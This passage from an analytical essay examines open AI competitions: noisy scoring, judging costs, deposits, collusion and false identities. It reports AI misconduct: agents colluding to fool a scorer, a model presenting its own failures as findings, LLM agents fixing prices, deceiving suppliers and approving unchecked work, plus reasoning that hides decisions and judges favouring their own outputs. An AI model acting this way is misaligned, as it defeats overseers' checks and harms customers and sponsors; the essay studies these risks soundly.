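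Another entrant, Ash, made more than 50 submissions before the release without getting the error below about 0.27. Ash then built a new model from the projects' source code. It had a worse public score of 0.36 but did nearly as well on a project left out of the fitting as on the others. Finally, Ash studied the released answers, wrote instructions for a language model based on its earlier mistakes, and got the error down to 0.0753. Ash posted these figures before the private evaluation, so they don't show which model was best on the other projects.

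Umer Farooq, who entered the part of GG24 that covered 98 main repositories, kept the weights close to a starting estimate. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, Farooq argues that a complex model would mostly fit noise because there were so few projects and the jury's answers kept changing. The same reasoning supports discounting a winner's lead for luck.

The three released projects had 162 dependencies in total. An entrant who trained a model on some of these dependencies found that its average error was 0.0029 on others from the same projects and 0.0151, five times as large, on a project left out of training. As with the brain recordings from seven people, the sample size that matters is the number of separate projects the jury judged, which here was three.

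## The cost of judging

A larger jury sample would make contest scores depend less on luck, but people have to supply the extra judgements. Open competitions rest on the assumption that checking an answer takes much less work than finding it, so a sponsor can let thousands of entrants search and pay only for the checking. This holds for some tasks, but for others, judging an entry takes expert time that hardly anyone wants to give, or the experts can't agree.

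### Proofs, programs and forecasts

Formal proofs fit the assumption best. A proof may take years to find, but if someone writes it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, checking it takes almost no human work. People still have to confirm that the code states the theorem they wanted, since a slip in a definition can turn a hard problem into an easy one. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version of an AI-made proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics. OpenAI had not released the written version, which runs to 1,147 pages. Without Lean, checking can take experts a long time, and about 400 of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October had no Lean code.

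Measuring a program costs about as much as running it. At $3 per chip-hour, training a Parameter Golf entry cost at most $4. Having an expert spend an hour checking the code for cheating might cost $100, which is why OpenAI built a bot to review entries first.

Scoring a forecast is practically free once the outcome is known, but the sponsor has to wait for the outcome and needs a lot of them. Suppose one forecaster's Brier score is better than another's by 0.01 on average, and the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2. For the gap to be twice its standard error, the sponsor needs

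(2 × 0.2 / 0.01)² = 1,600

independent questions. That is feasible for share prices, but not for the effects of new laws over 20 years.

Policy choices and research plans are even harder to judge, because the sponsor usually sees only what happened to the option it chose. A town that halves its bus fare, for example, can't observe how many passengers it would have had the next year at the old fare. Sponsors therefore resort to asking people which option looks better.

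### How well people judge

Deep Funding, for example, divides money among software projects. In its original version, 30 jurors cast 402 votes on 35 main projects, and 21 jurors cast 209 votes on the software those projects use. The second group's votes covered 144 of about 5,000 smaller projects, or less than 3%.

When exactly two jurors compared the same pair of main projects, they picked the same one 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For smaller projects they agreed 89% of the time, probably because many of those choices were easy, such as a vital library against a minor utility. These figures come from only 60 and 28 pairs, respectively. The median vote took 2.8 minutes for main projects and 1.3 minutes for smaller ones, and jurors who took longer did not make clearly better decisions.

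At these speeds, all 611 votes would take only about 23 hours, but it was hard to find people to cast them. *Lessons from Building Verdict* reports that the trial took about nine months to collect some 650 comparisons from 45 jurors, even though the organizers had invited them personally. Jurors disagreed about which project deserved more in 40% of cases. They also exaggerated the differences between projects. Their median answer was that one project deserved five times as much as the other, but the median ratio was only 1.8 in the weights that best fitted all the answers.

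Niemerg then built a better voting site, with AI-written summaries of the projects, and opened it to the public in December 2025. Buterin shared the announcement and many people visited, but after about three months only 20 or so jurors had completed the process. Most of the data came from people the programme's leader had contacted personally. Nearly all the judgements about dependencies came from his meetings or calls with a project's developers.

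Niemerg concluded that motivation was the main obstacle, and proposed withholding a project's money until someone connected with it had completed the evaluation. This would bring in well-informed jurors, but each would have a stake in the result.

The new site also showed jurors an AI recommendation for each pair. Niemerg based the recommendations on the weights from Gasquez's winning entry and instructed the model to depart from them less than 10% of the time. The recommendations made voting easier, but the jury's answers are supposed to be an independent test of such entries. If jurors lean towards the recommendations, entries that resemble Gasquez's will score better than they should.

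Specialists often disagree when they judge research alone. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers rated 135 research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Four researchers rated each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. This took about 40 minutes of expert time per proposal, according to the study's timetable. Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time.

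If every pair has a right answer, and each judge independently finds it with probability p, two judges agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

This gives an estimate of how good each judge is and how many a sponsor would need.

| | Two judges agree | One judge is right | Majority of five is right | Judges needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Funding, smaller projects | 89% | 94% | Over 99% | 1 |
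| Deep Funding, main projects | 63% | 75% | 90% | 5 |
| AI safety proposals, before discussion | 53% | 62% | 72% | 27 |

The last row is very uncertain because 53% is close to chance. Extra judges help only with mistakes. In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, but 23% came from different expectations about what would work and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. A majority vote on values shows which view is more common among the judges.

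After the researchers discussed their judgements, agreement with outside researchers rose only for those in which they said they were strongly confident. Agreement on these reached 68%, but they made up less than a fifth of the total. Across all judgements, agreement fell slightly, to 49%.

### How well AI models judge

The obvious way to make judging cheaper is to have AI models do it. Baig and colleagues turned their most reliable judgements into a test of 92 pairs of proposals, in which one researcher had strongly preferred one of the two. They estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The models chose it between about 41% and 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so luck could explain every score except that of the best model, Claude Fable 5, which did only narrowly better than chance.

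The 77% overstates how well people would judge a contest, where somebody has to judge the doubtful entries too. A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* also objected that neither side had the resources to form a considered opinion. But Fable 5 did worst on the comparisons that matter most in a contest, those between proposals that answer the same question. It chose correctly on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, and its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right. The models tended to favor the proposal that answered the question most directly, despite instructions not to, and they improved by 17 points on these same-question pairs when the researchers hid the question.

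Swapping the order of the two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. More thinking raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%, which suggests that better models would judge better. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, so strength at other tasks doesn't guarantee this kind of judgement.

A judge may also favour its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and found that models preferred their own output to better human work. If a contest's judge shares a base model with some of the entrants, this bias could decide the winner. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which more capable models were no less biased towards themselves than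 weaker ones, and sometimes more. The size of the bias seems to depend on the task. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) reports only a slight preference for stories from a judge's own model family.

People at Epoch AI graded the work by hand, which costs more than automatic scoring but revealed a large difference that the automatic scores had missed. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of automatically scored benchmarks.

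An earlier round of the same project shows why careful grading takes so long. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A judge who read only the conclusions would probably have believed that finding.

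Good presentation makes proposals harder to judge. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI research proposals with human-written papers published in 2026, without being told which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. A judge who relies on presentation to save time is therefore likely to miss the AI proposals' main weakness.

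Models may be more useful for finding faults than for picking winners. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, experts rejected both papers that agents had produced, but the agents' own AI reviews had already raised many of the same objections. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* reports that training can also improve a model's taste by rewarding it for matching the research community's response to ideas. But a judge trained this way would also learn the community's fashions.

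### When entries cost almost nothing

The curl project, which makes a free program for transferring data over the internet, has already had to judge many entries that took little effort to produce. From 2019, it paid people who reported security flaws in the program. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in July 2025 that about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop", which looked convincing but described no real flaw. Only about 5% of all reports described a genuine vulnerability. Three or four of the team's seven members typically worked on each report, for between half an hour and three hours. If three people spend an hour on each report and one report in 20 is genuine, the team spends 60 person-hours for every real flaw.

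Stenberg ended the payments at the end of January 2026, after the programme had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. By April, better AI had improved the reports but hadn't made them quicker to check. Stenberg said there was less slop, but a great many reports were arriving, a lot of them good, and he was spending hours a day on them.

The low-quality reports were a predictable response to the reward. Suppose a bounty pays $1,000, a report costs 10 cents to generate, and checking it costs the project $150. The sender breaks even if just 1 in 10,000 reports succeeds. At that rate, the project would spend $1.5 million on checking for each real flaw it found.

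### Deposits, random checks and staged review

A deposit that the sponsor returns only for valid reports makes senders more selective. With a deposit of D, the report in this example is worth sending if its chance of being valid is at least (D + 0.10) / (1,000 + D).

| Deposit | Lowest chance worth sending | Cost of checking per real flaw, at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | $1.5 million |
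| $20 | 2% | $7,600 |
| $150 | 13% | $1,150 |

Even a small deposit removes nearly all the junk entries. Stenberg had considered a refundable fee and thought it would work, but he found it hostile for an open project and didn't want to manage the money. A deposit also relies on the judge being right. If expert judgement is barely better than chance, as it was for the safety proposals, an honest entrant has about an even chance of losing the money. The sponsor shouldn't keep forfeited deposits, since it would then profit from rejecting good work.

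Random checks save the jury the most work when all entrants answer the same set of small questions, as they did in Deep Funding. A few hundred jury votes can score 30 entries or 3,000, so another entrant adds no work for the jury. This is the best way to limit the work of judging, although a larger field needs a larger sample to distinguish the best entrants from those that scored well by luck. The method doesn't work for research plans, because each plan is different and the jury learns little about one from judging another.

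A sponsor can use a cheap first stage to decide which of these entries the experts see. This works well when the first stage is a narrow, factual check. Niemerg had an AI agent search the code of 98 projects to see which of their 13,099 listed dependencies they actually used, for $10 to $15 in total.

Filtering by quality is riskier. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models could spot unsound research proposals, using expert judgements as the standard. The open model Llama 3.3 70B caught only 5.4% of the unsound proposals with an ordinary prompt. When told to be harsher, it caught 55.6% but also rejected about a quarter of the sound proposals.

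Suppose 1,000 proposals arrive, 100 of them sound, and experts need 40 minutes to read each one. Reading them all would take 667 hours. The harsher filter would pass 74 sound proposals and 400 unsound ones, which would take 316 hours to read, or about half the time. But if the best proposal is no more likely to pass than any other sound one, there is a 26% chance that no expert sees it. Newer models may filter better, though entrants will also learn to write for the filter. A sponsor can limit both problems by having experts read a random sample of the rejected proposals to estimate how many sound ones the filter is losing.

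### When a larger field stops paying

A sponsor should stop adding entrants when the expected gain from one more is less than the cost of judging it. In the earlier model of the best of many tries, another entry is worth judging as long as

v · a · √(1 − r) · (eₙ₊₁ − eₙ) > c

Here v is how much one standard deviation of quality is worth to the sponsor, r is the correlation between entries, and c is the cost of judging one entry. The term eₙ is the expected quality of the best of n independent entries, in standard deviations above the mean. The factor a measures how closely the judge's scores follow the real differences between entries, from 0 for a judge who guesses to 1 for a perfect one.

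With a perfect judge and v = $10,000, the rule gives these field sizes:

| Cost of judging one entry | Independent entries | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | About 1,400 | About 670 |
| $100 | About 40 | About 20 |
| $500 | 10 | 5 |

A contest that a program can score may therefore justify admitting more than a thousand entrants, while one that needs five hours of expert reading per entry should stop at ten or fewer. A less accurate judge lowers these numbers. If the noise in the scores is as large as the real differences between independent entries, *a* is about 0.7, and the number of entries in the middle row falls from 40 to about 30.

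If the sponsor can use every valid entry, as curl can, it should keep checking entries as long as the chance that an entry is valid, times the value of a valid entry, exceeds the cost of checking it. At $150 per check and a 5% success rate, a real flaw has to be worth at least $3,000 to the project. Raising the success rate to 50% would lower that to $300, so better entrants can justify a larger competition even if the cost per check stays the same.

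## Collusion and false identities

A larger field helps the sponsor only if the entrants compete with each other. If the café owner held her contest every month, the same ten bakers might agree to bring the cheapest sponge cakes they could make and take turns winning. This is collusion, meaning cooperation that benefits the entrants but defeats the purpose of the competition. A single baker could also enter under ten false names, and the owner would think ten bakers were competing when there was only one.

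Collusion is more dangerous when AI systems check each other's work, as in Drexler's open agency, because a reviewer that cooperates with a plan's author removes the main safeguard.

### Drexler's conditions and Yudkowsky's reply

Drexler believes that a designer can prevent collusion even among systems far more capable than people. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an essay adapted from his 2019 report, lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six opposite ones that disrupt it. The last column below applies his list to open competitions.

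| | Makes collusion easier | Disrupts collusion | In an open competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Many entrants, but perhaps few owners |
| Defectors | Collusion works if only some take part | Collusion fails unless everyone takes part | Depends on the rules |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Rival owners, but often the same base models |
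| Communication | Any two systems can talk | Information flows through a few limited channels | The sponsor can't control private contact |
| Repetition | Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions that others can hardly see | Many contests repeat and publish rankings |
| Shared knowledge | Everyone knows these circumstances | The systems don't share this knowledge | The rules are public |

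Drexler argues that good design creates most of the conditions that disrupt collusion. A company that wants reliable answers has reason to use several different systems to propose them and others to look for faults, and any one of these critics might expose a deception. It can also use fixed models that don't remember earlier problems, and give each one only the information its task requires.

These measures work only if the developer controls what the systems know and whom they can contact. The sponsor of an open competition has much less control, and its commitment to public rules and results conflicts with two of Drexler's conditions. Even a sponsor that runs all the agents may fail to keep them apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, reports that about 1,200 agents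 meant to be isolated from one another communicated and worked together to fool a scorer.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks Drexler's approach would fail against systems much smarter than their designers. If twenty such systems would all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, he considers it hubris to expect that people could prevent them from cooperating. Each system could predict how the others reason and cooperate with those likely to cooperate in return. People couldn't join this arrangement, because they can't predict the systems well enough.

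The systems could collude without sharing a goal. Suppose two of them have incompatible plans for the world, and people will switch both off unless they cooperate. If each values its own plan at 1 and every other outcome at 0, a coin toss between the two plans is worth 0.5 to each, and being switched off is worth 0. Only exactly opposed goals would remove this reason to cooperate, and Yudkowsky doubts that current training methods can produce them reliably. He also thinks it is risky to build AIs that look for each other's deceptions, since they would have to become good at reasoning about deception.

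Drexler replied that he claims only that some arrangements would work, so Yudkowsky would have to show that every possible one fails. He also rejects the picture of twenty minds with plans for the world, because a system can design or predict at a superhuman level without any lasting goal, and such a system gains nothing by conspiring.

Drexler is right about the logic, but a sponsor needs to know whether its own arrangement works, not just that a good one exists somewhere. The disagreement is largely about whether very capable systems will have goals that extend beyond their tasks. In an open competition, the entrants' owners already have such goals because they want the money, and they can use their agents to collude even if the agents have no goals of their own.

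A middle view is that a large and carefully designed group of AIs might resist collusion, while two unconstrained systems, such as two AIs debating in front of a human judge, would almost certainly collude once they became capable enough. This view is plausible because each additional member might defect, but nobody can yet test it on systems much smarter than people. An open competition provides a large group but lacks most of the careful design.

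Copies of one model are a special case because they can act together without communicating. Given the same input, they tend to give the same answer, even when that answer is deceptive. A copy deciding whether to expose another can also expect that the other would make the same choice in its place. Drexler accepts that a designer should sometimes count all the copies as a single source of information. He suggests limiting communication so that copies can't coordinate on anything new, and denying them a shared clock so that they can't synchronize their actions. Auditors could also restart a saved copy many times under different conditions to see when it misbehaves. An outside sponsor can't do any of this without knowing which entrants are copies.

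### When an agreement can last

A simple model shows when entrants with ordinary selfish motives could keep an agreement. Suppose ten equal entrants compete for $1,000 in every round. In the Tullock model, where an entrant's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, each can expect a profit of $10 per round. If they all agree to make no effort and share the prize, each gets $100. But an entrant that secretly makes a tiny effort wins the whole $1,000. The others then stop cooperating for good, and everyone's expected profit returns to $10 per round.

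The defector gains $900 once and loses $90 in every later round. With n entrants and a prize of V, the gain is

V − V/n = V(n − 1)/n

and the loss in each later round is

V/n − V/n² = V(n − 1)/n²

so the gain is exactly n times the loss. Let δ be the value of the next round compared with the present one. All later rounds together are worth δ + δ² + δ³ + …, or δ/(1 − δ), times as much as one present round. Defecting doesn't pay if

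δ/(1 − δ) ≥ n, which means δ ≥ n/(n + 1)

If the entrants care as much about money later as about money now, δ is just the chance that there will be another round.

| Entrants | Lowest δ at which the agreement holds | Expected number of rounds at that δ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 101 |

A large field therefore makes collusion harder, but frequent rounds make it easier. If a contest runs every day and is sure to continue, an entrant that discounts money by 10% a year values tomorrow's prize at 0.9997 of today's. By the formula, an agreement among roughly 3,500 entrants could last. AI agents can compete daily or hourly, so a large field alone may protect such a contest much less than it would protect an annual one.

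The condition shows that an agreement can last, not that entrants will reach one. It also assumes that they never know which round will be the last. If they do, everyone will defect in that round. Cooperating in the round before then brings no future reward, so everyone will defect in that round too, and so on back to the first.

Entrants must also be able to tell when somebody has cheated. If scores depend heavily on luck, an honest member of the group may score suspiciously well and be punished by mistake. Punishment also costs the punishers $90 a round, so they may prefer to forgive a defector, which makes the threat less believable.

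The sponsor can refuse to pay for worthless work. Suppose it sets a minimum score that costs $200 to reach. The ten entrants can then take turns winning, with one spending $200 each round while the others do nothing. Each earns an average of $80 per round, still far more than $10. The sponsor gets the minimum it asked for but loses the benefit of competition above it. A minimum that rises with the best result so far, as when a contest pays only for new records, would leave the group less to share.

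The most important omission is entry by outsiders. Any of them can win the $1,000 with a tiny effort, so the group has to admit each newcomer or go back to competing. If ten more join, each member's share falls from $100 to $50. False names make the problem worse. If one of the original ten members invents nine others and the group splits the prize equally among the 19 names, that member collects ten shares, or $526. A cartel is therefore hard to maintain in an anonymous contest that anyone can enter, unless its members can identify one another.

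### High prices without an agreement

Pricing experiments test whether AI agents avoid competition. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports an experiment in which two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each unit cost $1 to make. In a single round, if each firm chose its most profitable price given the other's, both would charge $1.47, while a monopolist owning both firms would charge $1.92.

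The agents couldn't communicate. They saw both firms' past prices and their own sales, and wrote notes for themselves to read in the next round. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation. One version added that they should not do anything that undermined profitability, and another added that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. With the reminder about lower prices, prices averaged about $1.69 over the last 50 rounds. With the warning about profitability, prices were higher and total profits came close to a monopolist's. When an agent with one version faced an agent with the other, both charged more than the competitive price, so this much variety in instructions did not restore competition.

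Fish and colleagues traced part of the effect to a fear of price wars. They went back to earlier points in the experiment and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, which raised its next price by about 4 cents on average. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by about the same amount. The agents also tended to follow each other's price changes, though only slightly. This fits the repeated contest, where the prospect of retaliation discourages undercutting.

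The researchers got a similar result from a newer model, GPT-5.2, when they repeated the experiment in February 2026 with the warning about profitability. The average price was $1.79, and the firms gained a little under half of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. Asking a model about its intentions does not protect against collusion. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said no.

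They also tested auctions, which are closer to the markets where agents bid for the next step of a task. Two bidders valued an item equally, so competition should have pushed their bids up to that value. Each bidder kept an average of 11.5% of the value as profit when told that lower bids mean lower payments, but 0.6% when told that higher bids win more often. In a chain of auctions like that of Gemp and colleagues, low bids would underpay the agents that did the earlier steps.

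*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the pricing experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. Prices were usually above the competitive level with the warning about profitability, but averaged slightly below it with the reminder about lower prices. Garra then tried three ways of reducing the high prices, measuring prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

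| Change to the market | Average price on this scale | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that a regulator is watching | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden penalty that grows with overcharging | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The third seller set its prices at random around the old competitive price, and the scale accounts for the drop in the competitive price when a third seller enters. This is encouraging for open competitions, since even an outsider pricing at random can disturb two cautious sellers. But this outsider was a simple program that couldn't join them in keeping prices up, and a newcomer based on a language model might soon learn to do so. The sizes of these effects are also very uncertain, because each condition had seven runs of one model.

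High prices alone don't prove collusion, because agents can also miss the competitive price by trading badly, as they did in the experiment by Struski and colleagues. The experiments with replaced notes are better evidence of collusion, because they show that thoughts of retaliation change the price.

A sponsor also can't rely on reading the agents' reasoning to detect collusion. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes an experiment in which the most collusive model's reasoning openly expressed a wish to cooperate but didn't faithfully reflect how the model made decisions. The model with the most faithful reasoning also kept prices above the competitive level. The survey notes that most of this evidence comes from simulated markets, and that few studies have examined agents trading together in a live one.

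### Agents that can talk to each other

Entrants in an open competition can usually contact one another, which none of the pricing agents above could do. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) let sellers exchange messages in a simulated metals market. Five sellers valued each lot at $80 and five buyers valued it at $100, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. All agents in the conditions below used GPT-4.1.

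| Condition | Average price |
|---|---|
| No messages between sellers | $87.71 |
| Messages allowed | $90.52 |
| Messages, with an overseer reading them | $86.24 |
| Messages, with pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 |
| Messages, with both the overseer and the pressure | $96.16 |

Sellers who could send messages showed more attempts to coordinate in their reasoning, and their asking prices moved closer together. The effect on actual trades was small enough to be due to chance. These sellers also earned less in total than those without messages ($451 compared with $613), probably because higher prices lost them trades, although these figures vary a lot between sessions.

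Under the instructions, the overseer could take away a seller's licence. This threat lowered prices when sellers faced no opposing pressure, but it made almost no difference once the chief executive threatened to decommission agents that didn't keep up healthy profit margins. The executive also said that management tracked the average price of each agent's trades. Sellers under this pressure got much higher prices but no clear increase in profit, so they may have been trying to raise their average price at the expense of profit.

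An informal forum report, *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, describes a stronger effect in smaller auctions, which had three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds. All the models tested used the messaging channel to agree on minimum prices and enforce them.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has them run simulated vending machines in competition with each other. The company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to initiate price collusion. In other business simulations at the company, the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. It also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so it could dictate the competitor's prices.

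*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a later test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and emailed each other under pseudonyms. The models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, citing a TechCrunch article). Such an agreement could have lasted because the three sellers competed repeatedly over a year, but this one failed almost immediately, and the price cut at first saved customers only one cent a bottle.

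Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no collusion among these three newer models in four games, but all of them deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. Four games are too few to show that these models never collude. A sponsor also can't assume that agents that compete honestly with each other will treat everyone else honestly.

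Removing the reward for collusion may not stop it once it has started. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that had to verify each other's work. The verification rule was impossible to satisfy, and the reward favoured accepting the work anyway, so the agents learned to approve work that neither had checked. They often continued after the experimenter told them that the reward had stopped. When a new agent replaced one member of a pair, the remaining agent still accepted some unverified work. If the reward was still in place, the new pair also began to collude, even when the new agent was a different model.

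Wiping the agents' memories ended the collusion every time, which supports Drexler's advice to use models that don't remember earlier problems. Changing the verification rule so that agents could satisfy it also ended the collusion at once, without a monitor. A sponsor can take both steps with its own AI judges, but it can't erase what an outside entrant remembers.

### Undercutting until one seller is left

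Competition can also go too far. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated five firms that sold the same product for a year. Each unit cost $1, and the firms also had to pay overheads and a tax on their cash. Every customer compared three firms and bought from the cheapest. The researchers ran the simulation three times with each model, for 15 firms per model.

| Model | Firms that went bankrupt | Average final price |
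|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13 of 15 | $3.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 of 15 | $3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 15 | $1.94 |

The Gemini firms cut their prices below cost until most of them went bankrupt, and the surviving monopolist then raised its price to more than three times the unit cost. GPT-5.4 followed a similar pattern. Firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept their price stable, and all of them survived. Their profits were thin because of other costs, although their price of almost twice the unit cost might look like collusion.

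These markets were very different from those in which agents kept prices high, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Fish and colleagues had only two firms with slightly different products, so a small price cut attracted only some of the rival's customers. Their agents also saw the last 100 rounds. *Agent Bazaar* had more firms, the cheapest visible one won every sale, and the agents saw only the last three days. High prices are harder to sustain when there are more rivals, more to gain from undercutting and less history to support cooperation.

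Karten and colleagues instructed some firms to keep their prices above cost and not match competitors' price cuts. This reduced bankruptcies when customers compared few firms. When customers compared all five, at least 65% of the firms failed even if all of them had these instructions. But a member of a price-fixing cartel would follow much the same instructions. A sponsor that wants sellers to survive has to decide how high a price it will tolerate, and that makes collusion harder to recognize.

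### One owner behind many names

False identities can make a small group look like a large field. Suppose two owners each enter a repeated contest under 50 names. Only two parties have to cooperate, so a δ of 0.67 is enough for an agreement. The sponsor, who counts 100 entrants, may believe it requires 0.99.

The payment rule determines whether using extra names earns their owner more. In the Tullock raffle it doesn't, since ten names with one ticket each have the same combined chance of winning as one name with ten tickets. Deep Funding's mixture rule also pays nothing extra for exact copies, but slightly altered copies can earn more. A rule that gives each entrant a fixed payment or a vote rewards anyone who invents extra entrants.

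Names are also valuable because they carry reputations. In another *Agent Bazaar* experiment, twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers, and one dishonest agent ran three, six or nine of the sellers. It described poor cars as good ones, in a different writing style for each name. When a name's share of positive reviews fell below 30%, the agent dropped the name and took a new one. The experimenters gave the agent this role, so the test measures how well buyers resist such a fraud, not how often agents would attempt it.

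The buyers resisted the false sellers fairly well. The dishonest agent took less than 5% of the revenue when it ran three false sellers and 10 to 17% when it ran nine. But buyers became wary of all sellers, and bids fell from about ten per round to six. The false sellers' ratings usually dropped to between 40 and 50%, while honest sellers stayed near 100%, yet buyers didn't use this difference consistently. Telling buyers to compare each car's price, description and seller rating cut the dishonest agent's share by roughly 30% when it ran six false sellers.

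The market made the fraud much easier by giving each new name a rating of 80%, which was always higher than the rating of the name the agent had just abandoned. Starting newcomers at zero would remove this advantage but also hold back honest newcomers, which an open competition is supposed to welcome. A deposit would have to be large to deter fraud, since a car worth $5,000 to the buyer could sell as a good one for $27,500 or more. Holding the payment until the buyer had seen the car would work better, because buyers in the simulation discovered a car's true quality as soon as they bought it.

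False names do the most damage when entrants review each other's work. Suppose a sponsor draws three reviewers at random from a large pool in which one entrant secretly controls 30% of the names. Suppose also that the honest reviewers always judge correctly and the ones it controls vote as the entrant wants.

| Rule | Chance that the entrant gets its own bad plan approved | Chance that it can block a rival's good plan |
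|---|---|---|
| The majority decides | 22% | 22% |
| One objection is enough to reject | 3% | 66% |

The stricter rule applies Drexler's condition that one defector should be able to spoil the collusion. It works well against bad plans, but it also lets a single entrant block a rival's good plan with a false objection. The sponsor can prevent this by having a person examine each objection before rejecting a plan, so that a false one only wastes that person's time.

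Ownership checks on each name would remove much of the problem but would somewhat reduce privacy and openness. They would not reveal that two honest owners had built their agents on the same model, so a sponsor that relies on independent reviewers would also need to know the base models.

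## Whether a competition removes the single optimizer

Even if every entrant is honest and independent, picking the highest-scoring of many entries is a form of optimization. A competition can therefore optimize strongly for one goal without a single agent in charge. Some of that optimization comes from the selection itself, and the rest comes from the entrants, the companies that supply their models, and the sponsor.

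### How strongly a contest selects

AI developers often have a language model write n answers and keep the one with the highest score. To measure the effect, they compare how often each answer appears among the winners with how often the model normally gives it, and take the logarithm of the ratio. An answer that is ten times as common among the winners therefore counts as the logarithm of 10. The average of these logarithms over the winning answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural and is zero if selection doesn't change how often each answer appears.

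The same measure works for a contest if the entries are independent draws from one population. Let u be the share of the population that an entry beats. A random entry is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1. For the best of n entries, the density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is highest near 1, and the average of ln u is −1/n. The divergence is therefore

ln n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For 1,000 entries, this is 6.9 − 1.0, or 5.9 nats.

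*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this widely used formula is only an upper limit. It is nearly exact when two entries are unlikely to be the same. But suppose every entrant proposes one of the same two designs, each equally likely. Selection can at most double the frequency of the better design, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Ten entries come within 0.01 of that limit, and another 990 add almost nothing. Similar entrants therefore weaken the selection and reduce the sponsor's gain from a large field.

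The number of nats measures how much selection changes the outcome, but not whether the change is dangerous. If a fraction p of the population has some harmful feature, the winner of n entries has that feature with probability at most np. So a plan that only one entrant in a million would submit has at most a 0.1% chance of winning a contest with 1,000 entries, however high it scores.

That protection disappears if the contest repeats and entrants learn from the winners. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training language models, points out that taking the best of N from a population of best-of-N winners is the same as taking the best of N² from the original population. After M rounds, it is the same as taking the best of Nᴹ. The last column of the table assumes that one entry in a million in the original population is harmful and would beat all the others.

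| Rounds of ten entries | Equivalent single contest | Selection, in nats | Chance that a harmful entry wins the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 entries | 1.4 | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1,000 entries | 5.9 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 1 million entries | 12.8 | 63% |
| 7 | 10 million entries | 15.1 | Over 99.9% |

This case is idealized because entrants would have to learn the full range of winning entries, which takes far more than ten examples. Exact copies of one winner would add nothing new. But entrants usually change what they copy, so a later round can include entries that no first-round entrant would have produced. The agents on EinsteinArena reached 594 spheres this way, and Economy of Minds works similarly when it alters the prompts of its richest agent.

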